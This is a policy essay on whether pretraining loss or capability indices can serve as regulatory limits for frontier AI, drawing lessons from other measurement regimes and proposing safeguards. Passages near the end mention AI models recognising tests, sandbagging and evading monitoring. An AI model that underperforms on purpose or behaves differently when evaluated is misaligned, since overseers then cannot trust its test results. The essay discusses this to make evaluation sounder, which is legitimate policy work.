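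Loss has advantages as the basis for a threshold. Like training compute, it does not depend on a tester's skill at elicitation, and a developer can track it during training and anticipate reaching a limit. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as increases in scale. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also outlasted most benchmarks.

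### Tokens, bytes and private texts

Companies cut text into tokens in different ways, and this changes the loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Total loss | 200 | 200 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The models are equally good, since each could compress the text to about 36 bytes. But a limit of 0.70 per token would stop Company B and not Company A. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing loss per token without adjustment would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had made no specific proposal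 yet and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was easy.

They were right about the adjustment, because a text has the same number of bytes however it is cut up, so dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. The same problem can arise within one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, that came with GPT-4o. It has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high and the progress since GPT-4 too small.

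Measuring loss per byte does not make scores comparable if the companies use different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. One advantage is that a model can't have memorised text that never left the company. But some code is more repetitive and easier to predict, so two identical models could easily score 0.15 per byte at one company and 0.25 at the other. American analysts made the same kind of error when they estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula for Nevada's rock.

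Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even that comparison may be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly due to how it was measured, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. Critics have also objected that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss may have fallen faster on code than on other writing.

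The range between 0.70 and 0.68 is only 0.02 wide, while the choice of tokeniser alone moved the figure by 0.175 in the example above. Loss may already be precise enough to show when a company's new model has moved beyond its last one, if the company uses the same tokeniser and text for both. When models from different companies are compared, the errors are several times larger than the 0.02 range.

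### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the curve runs from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

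Kaplan partly welcomes the proposal. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he wants to work with other companies on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give these figures:

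| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too. A safety limit needs an upper bound, because it has to rule out dangerous abilities in the models it lets through.

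OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Yet capabilities improved faster than before for much of that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the period since then favours Pachocki. OpenAI's loss has fallen a long way since GPT-5.3, so a limit based on it would have been more informative in 2026 than in 2024.

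The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability, for example by changing how it trains or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. His evidence, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that faulty ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents.

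That is a reason to worry about badly built environments, but it does not show that a model with more reinforcement learning and less pretraining would be more dangerous overall. Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

### How the capability index works

Kaplan's main argument depends on the index, so it matters how far anyone can trust the scores. The index is a way round the saturation of single benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains how to join about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects them, which in its usual form is:

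expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results for around 200 models.

This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. One model takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is about 2 units more difficult. A second model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. A third takes only the hard one and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. The third model is therefore about 3 units more capable than the second.

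The units have no natural size or zero point, so o3's score of 149 does not make it 17% more capable than GPT-4o, which scores 127. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154, with an interval of about 151.5 to 158.4. With errors of that size, the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to attribute to error.

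Epoch AI admits that a single number oversimplifies what models can do. Companies can also train for particular benchmarks, and results vary with how the tester runs the model. These problems are tolerable in a research tool, but a law based on the index would have another. The method estimates all the values together, so adding a benchmark can change the scores of models already rated, and a model could cross a legal line without anyone retraining it. In January, METR's new tasks changed its time horizon estimates for existing models in the same way.

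### How much would a cap slow progress?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, tried to measure the gains that loss does not capture. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, so he could measure every model's loss on the same texts and correct for differences between their tokenisers. Nobody outside the companies can do this for GPT-6.2 or Claude.

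He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted an equation of this form:

index score = a + b × (loss before later training) + c × (release date)

The value of c measures how fast scores rise over time among models with equal loss. Ivanov found a rise of 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The rise at equal loss is 52% of that improvement, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

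If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. After two years under the cap, models would have gained about 14 points, which would otherwise have taken just over one year. Ivanov says this slowdown could still be worthwhile and might even be the right amount.

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also measured loss on three mixtures of text, made up of web pages, code and miscellaneous writing, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the result. This weakens the objection that OpenAI should not have measured loss on code, at least for these models. Results on individual sets of text sometimes differed more, so a regulator would be wise to use a mixture.

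Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate is much less certain for the leading companies. The models he studied come from a period with no cap. If there were a cap, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to later training, and scores at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than 6.9 points a year. His sample also contains only reasoning models, so it misses the largest known gain of this kind, the step from ordinary models to reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3, released about a year apart, differed by 22 points, and another invention on that scale could make a cap ineffective.

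The estimate could also be too high, because developers of open-weight models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models. Some of the gain at a fixed loss may therefore come from better pretraining at other companies, which a cap on everyone would slow. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The estimate suggests that gains after pretraining are too large for a rule to ignore, but it is not a forecast of what a cap would do.

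### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies have so far wanted the lowest pretraining loss they can get, so they have had no reason to inflate it. A limit based on loss would give them one. Carmakers likewise had no reason to want high emissions readings until the EU based their future targets on those readings.

Raising the loss is easy in principle. Suppose a company alters a model to always reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless token that never occurs. The probability of every correct token falls by a tenth, which raises the loss by 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of 0.785, well outside Pachocki's range. The company could restore the original model exactly by deleting the token. Ivanov gives an even simpler example, a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could still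 be extremely capable.

An inspector with access to the model would notice either trick. Subtler methods, such as leaving the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and adding it later, would be harder to prove. Companies also decide where pretraining ends, so a company could give the last part another name and report the loss from before that point.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game. Both may be right, but how perplexity compares with other measures matters less than whether an independent party can examine the model.

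### What a binding limit would need

The companies would first need a common text that is large, mixed, and newer than any tested model's training data, as Ivanov's texts were. The text would also have to stay secret, because a company that trained on it would lower its model's loss without improving the model. A leak could also push an honest company over the limit by accident. Later models would eventually be trained on data newer than the text, so the rule would need a procedure for replacing it. Testing a set of models on both the old text and the new one would give a conversion rule, as a similar comparison did for HbA1c, provided that the models stayed in nearly the same order.

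Someone other than the developer would then have to run the test, with access to the model as it was at the end of pretraining. Taking the text to the company risks a leak, and taking the model out risks theft, so the tester would most likely work inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises a similar arrangement, with embedded evaluators from several organisations who have access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

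In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Loss figures are sensitive for the same reason. A tester could instead publish only whether a model had crossed the limit, which would reveal far less than a loss curve.

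The hardest part is designing a rule for gains made after pretraining. One option is to tighten the loss limit every year by enough to offset the gains that Ivanov estimated. But the rate of those gains is uncertain and the rule itself would change it, and a tighter limit would soon cover models that companies already sell. Another option is to add a second limit, on the capability index, and act when a model crosses either one. The loss limit would have caught GPT-4.5, and the index limit could have caught o3. Using both would produce more false alarms, and companies would have to freeze one version of the index or agree on how to convert between versions.

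Kaplan goes further and proposes tracking loss together with overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete measure, and Kaplan has now named one.

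His measures are closer to what people fear, so they are probably more valid, but testers would find it harder to agree on them. METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence on research speed, even with access to the company's internal data. Loss could sensibly serve as the early and exact trigger, with the other measures as grounds for stopping a model that loss misses. That is consistent with Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements", although he has not said what those are.

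Neither man has settled how a limit would end. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is a research aim, not yet a test that a company could pass or fail. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He and Lorica point out that companies could keep improving their training methods during a pause, so the first model afterward might be a large jump. The terms for lifting a limit would therefore need as much care as the limit itself. There may be little time to agree on them, because OpenAI's loss has fallen by roughly 0.15 since GPT-5.2, about a year ago, and at that rate its models would reach 0.70 during 2027.

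## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards worked

A limit on pretraining loss would rely on figures from the companies it restrains, unless someone else ran the test. Carmakers and computer exporters also measured their own products, whereas a hospital laboratory gains nothing from a high or low HbA1c result. The nine measures differ in several other ways too:

| Measure | Who measures | Do they gain from the result? | Independent check | How fast the measured thing changes | How revisions were handled |
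|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Laboratories and other users | Rarely | National laboratories | Not at all | New named scales with tables of differences |
| HbA1c | Medical laboratories | Rarely | Reference networks | Not at all | Conversion equation, both units for a time |
| Nuclear yield | The rival government | Yes, politically | None until 1988 | Slowly | Secret corrections, then joint calibration |
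| Computing speed | Exporters, from data sheets | Yes | Audits of the limits, not the ratings | Quickly | Repeated increases, then a new formula with a looser limit |
| Car emissions | Carmakers and test laboratories | Yes | Random tests, later fuel meters | Slowly | Two values per car, then converted targets |
| Training compute | Developers | Yes | Rough outside estimates | Quickly | EU can amend by delegated act, California only by statute |
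| Dangerous capabilities | Mostly developers | Yes | Some outside testing | Quickly | Companies rewrite their own policies |
| METR's time horizon | A nonprofit | Not directly | Outside reanalysis | Doubles about every 3.6 months | Old and new values side by side |
| Pretraining loss | Developers | Yes, if a limit applied | None yet | Quickly | No agreed procedure |

Temperature and HbA1c are the most mature of these measures. The people who take the readings rarely gain from the results, independent laboratories check the readings, and the property being measured stays the same. Both measures have all three advantages, so these two cases don't show which advantage matters most.

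Two other cases help separate the effects of rapid change from those of the measurer's interests. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan was the same in 1990 as in 1976, but the American government dropped its charge of "likely violation" within two years of the first joint measurements. The end of the Cold War may also have contributed, but the case suggests that an independent check can settle a dispute even between rivals. METR does not gain directly from a high or low result, and outsiders can recalculate its figures, yet its estimates remain uncertain because models keep becoming too capable for its tasks to measure well. Rapid change can therefore keep a measure immature even when the measurer is open and has little to gain.

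### Why AI measures are harder to revise

AI capability can change a great deal while officials revise a single rule. If the horizon of the best public models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a one-year revision (12/3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10). A horizon of 27 hours at the start would be about 270 hours at the end. A test designed for the earlier models would probably no longer work, although a horizon ten times as long does not make the models ten times as capable. In 1997 experts recommended reviewing measures of computing speed every two years, which at this rate would allow a hundredfold change between reviews.

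Government testers already face this problem. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai released the model's successor 59 days later.

Officials can either revise the rule faster or set a lower threshold. To keep the horizon from more than doubling between revisions, they would have to complete each one in 3.6 months. If a revision takes a year, they would have to set the threshold at about a tenth of the horizon that worries them, and the rule would then cover many harmless models.

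AI regulators also have few outcomes to check a threshold against, whereas a clinical trial supported the 7% target for HbA1c. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. A regulator can therefore convert a capability threshold accurately from an old test to a new one and still not know whether the original threshold was right. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because investigators can study actual break-ins.

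Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars did too, but engineers had written the software and courts could punish the company. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so penalties alone will not prevent this. Sandbagging could also defeat Regnault's check on thermometers. If a model underperforms by the same amount on every version of a test, the results will match even though they are all wrong.

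### Declaring what a test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and justify them to outside experts. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe:

1. The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
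2. A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous task either.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

Suppose a company says its model can't help novices make a biological weapon because it scores badly on virology questions. This claim relies on the second assumption, that a model must be able to answer such questions before it can give dangerous help. If a simpler route to a weapon needs little of this knowledge, a model with a low score could still help a novice follow it.

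Claims about future models need further assumptions. One is that warning signs appear far enough before the dangerous ability for a test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can predict the size of this gap, or even whether there will be one.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people than about testing AI systems that act on their own. Testers can have more access than ordinary users, including versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If they still can't get dangerous help from it, most users probably can't either. For a system acting on its own, testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently show that the testers had found it.

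The proposal also includes a much stricter rule that development of high-risk systems should stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified yet, so the rule would probably halt work on the most advanced models immediately.

A regulator could require the declaration without the halt. This would add little burden, and the nuclear dispute suggests that it would help. If American officials had been required to state publicly that their formula depended on how much Kazakh rock absorbed P waves, Congress would have seen the need for calibration much earlier. But a company can write assumptions too vague to refute, so reviewers would need the expertise and access to insist on testable ones.

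### Eight safeguards

*A rule can name the test method and its version*, so that a change in the test can't change the threshold unnoticed. The temperature scales and the European conversion software for cars both worked this way. The named version may become obsolete, as MTOPS did after Congress wrote it into law. A legislature can reduce this risk by putting the version in an annex and stating who may replace it.

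*Measuring both ways during a transition* shows how the old and new methods are related before anyone has to rely on the new one, as it did for HbA1c. But when European authorities recorded two emissions values for each car, carmakers could profit by inflating one of them, so someone has to check for errors in both directions. A rule for AI could also require developers to keep copies of older models for testing.

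*Converting the limit at equal stringency* keeps an improvement in measurement separate from a decision to make the rule stricter or looser. A single new number can keep the limit equally strict only if the old and new methods rank what they measure in nearly the same order, as they did for HbA1c but not for computing speed. If the order changes, officials should publish which products gain and which lose. Conversion also preserves any mistake in the original limit.

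*A threshold should have a numerical tolerance band.* The European road test had one, but the 1974 nuclear treaty did not. A band wider than the known measurement error loosens the limit, as the first conformity factor did. Whether the band should sit above or below the limit depends on the decision. A regulator that wants early warning can require safeguards for readings slightly below the limit and reserve fines for readings clearly above it. American officials made no such distinction with Soviet tests.

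One safeguard is to schedule reviews and publish the reasons for their decisions. The Commission lowered the conformity factor this way, and carmakers could see why. Published reasons aren't always good. The case for raising the computer threshold in 2002 was weak, but the GAO could show this only because the president had to submit it to Congress. Officials may also hold a review and decide nothing, or postpone its result at the last moment, as happened with plug-in hybrids. For AI, a review should also start automatically when the best models approach the maximum score on the test.

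One safeguard is to make the classification a presumption that a company can rebut. The regulator can then correct an error for one product without changing the threshold for everyone. Among these cases, only the AI Act uses this safeguard, and its enforcement powers are too recent to show whether it works. It could fail if the regulator has too few experts to judge the arguments, or if decisions take too long. A designated provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, which is long enough for the leading time horizon to triple.

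*Funding for independent reference laboratories.* The HbA1c networks brought laboratories' results much closer together, and the joint nuclear experiments let each side take its own readings. A reference laboratory can still spread its own error to everyone who calibrates against it, so it should periodically compare its test with a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with human users.

Regulators should protect companies that complied under the old version of a measure, as carmakers were protected when the Commission updated its conversion software. However, companies may use this protection to rush products through before a stricter version arrives, and an AI model can remain dangerous for as long as people use it. The protection should therefore shield companies from penalties for past conduct but give them only a short time to meet the new standard. Companies that prepared early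 for an announced change deserve some protection too.

The evidence is strongest for dual measurement, conversion and reference laboratories, because HbA1c testing used all three while its reported values changed greatly. The evidence is weakest for rebuttal.

### An invented threshold

Suppose a law requires stronger protection against theft for any model that scores at least 60 out of 100 on version 1 of a hacking test. The law names the version in an annex. After a year the best models score above 95, so an independent laboratory prepares a harder version 2.

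For three months the laboratory runs 30 models on both versions, including older ones that developers have had to keep. The results lie close to a straight line:

version 2 score = 0.8 × version 1 score − 8

The limit of 60 therefore becomes (0.8 × 60) − 8, or 40. If the regulator kept the number 60, the rule would be much looser even though its text had not changed, because it would cover only models that would have scored 85 or more on version 1.

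Repeated runs of version 2 differ by about 2 points (one standard deviation), so the average of four runs has a standard error of about 1 point. The regulator thinks a missed model is worse than a false alarm, so it presumes that any model averaging 38 or more needs the protection. A model whose true score is 40 then has only about a 2% chance of averaging below 38. But the regulator fines a company for lacking the protection only if the model averages at least 42.

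Four of the models show what happens next:

| Model | Version 1 | Predicted on version 2 | Measured on version 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 52 | 53 | Stays covered |
| B | 62 | 41.6 | 41 | Released after a rebuttal |
| C | 61 | 40.8 | 36 | Stays covered after a retest |
| D | 55 | 36 | 43 | Newly covered, with 60 days to comply |

B's developer argues that the model earns most of its points in a programming language that few important systems still use. The laboratory replaces those tasks with ones in current languages, and B's average falls to 33. The regulator releases B, but the developer's next model will need its own test.

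C scored almost five points lower than predicted. Either version 1 overrated it or the laboratory's prompts suited it badly. When the laboratory tried better prompts, C averaged 41, and the protection stayed in place.

D does better than predicted because version 2 includes longer attacks. Its developer complied with version 1, so it owes no fine for the past year. The developer now has 60 days to protect the model, and any successor model must comply from its release.

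From the laboratory's work, the regulator also concludes that serious attacks become possible at a score of 35. It first converts the limit of 60 on version 1 to 40 on the new version, then lowers it to 35 in a separate published decision. The lower limit is equivalent to about 54 on version 1. Developers can see that the second step makes the rule stricter and can challenge the evidence for it without disputing the conversion.

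These steps would not reveal sandbagging. If all 30 models had underperformed on both versions, the line might have fitted just as well, and the limit would still have missed dangerous models.

### Public work on shared methods in 2026

A regulator would struggle to follow that example today because there is no agreed test or established reference laboratory for dangerous AI capabilities. Governments have begun to write common methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January, describes consistent practices for sound evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results, which would make some of the assumptions behind a score visible.

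In July, institutes from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define the ability before choosing a test, and to check automatic graders against human judgement. It also advises them to score every model in the same way, though they may vary the prompts to find each model's best performance. If they change the test as they go, they should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

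These are good foundations for a threshold, and the record of changes would make later conversions much easier. But the guide doesn't explain how to interpret the results or cover uplift trials or tests of AI agents in any depth. A regulator needs all three to decide whether a score indicates a dangerous capability.

Work on uplift trials is at an earlier stage. NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found two emerging solutions to their difficulties: shared libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded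 versions. Both would help a regulator compare trials from different years.

NIST has also started to test models on data that developers have not seen (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret data makes it harder to train for the test. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) instead helps each organisation build an assessment for its own needs. That may suit a hospital buying software, but a law that applies to many developers needs results that officials can compare.

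NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American centre that evaluates leading models, could become a reference laboratory. Its priorities include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Other countries may therefore hesitate to accept its results as neutral.

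Secrecy is another obstacle. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but the government did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There may be good reasons to hide test questions, but if the framework itself is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a later version is stricter.

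### Wait, act now, or do without a number

Experts want thresholds to have qualities that current AI measures often lack. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by an Oxford research initiative, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were:

| Statement | Average |
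|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Weak evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
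| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The researchers used "future-proof" to mean that officials should update thresholds often. The experts therefore wanted frequent revision, but they doubted the evaluations that revision would depend on. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to select models for scrutiny (average −0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so this gap is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues note that they did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all, so the survey can't settle that question.

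People who want to wait for sound measures can point to the harm that poor ones have done. A disputed formula led one nuclear power to accuse another of breaking a treaty, and the United States kept an inadequate measure of computing speed for years because it was in a statute. Companies will also resist correcting a number once they have planned around it. But a company may want governments to delay rules until the tests improve, while Barnett and Thiergart would instead delay the most dangerous AI development. Both start from the weakness of the tests, but they disagree about who should bear the burden.

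The case for using measures now is that use exposes their faults and gives people a reason to fix them. Pressure to make HbA1c results agree grew once doctors had a target. In the nuclear dispute, senators who waited for better measurement delayed the calibration data that would have improved it. But use does not guarantee improvement. The old European car test became less accurate while it was in force because carmakers learned to exploit it. A measure improves with use only if someone independent looks for its errors and has the power to correct them.

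A third group would rely on duties that don't depend on a capability score, such as requiring companies to secure their models, report serious incidents and pay for any harm their models cause. Companies can't avoid these duties by scoring just below a threshold, and the duties still apply when a benchmark becomes outdated. But a company may not know how much security is enough until a court or regulator decides after an accident, which is too late if the accident is catastrophic. Officials would also still have to judge what a model can do, without an agreed method.

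How accurate a measure must be depends on the consequences of an error. An approximate figure is enough to decide which developers must let a laboratory examine their models, because a false alarm only takes up some of their time and money. It is not enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may train its next model. While the measures improve, security and incident reporting requirements can apply without a capability threshold, but a legislature must still specify which companies they cover. California applied its heaviest requirements only to companies above a certain revenue, which accountants already know how to measure, although it is a poor guide to danger.
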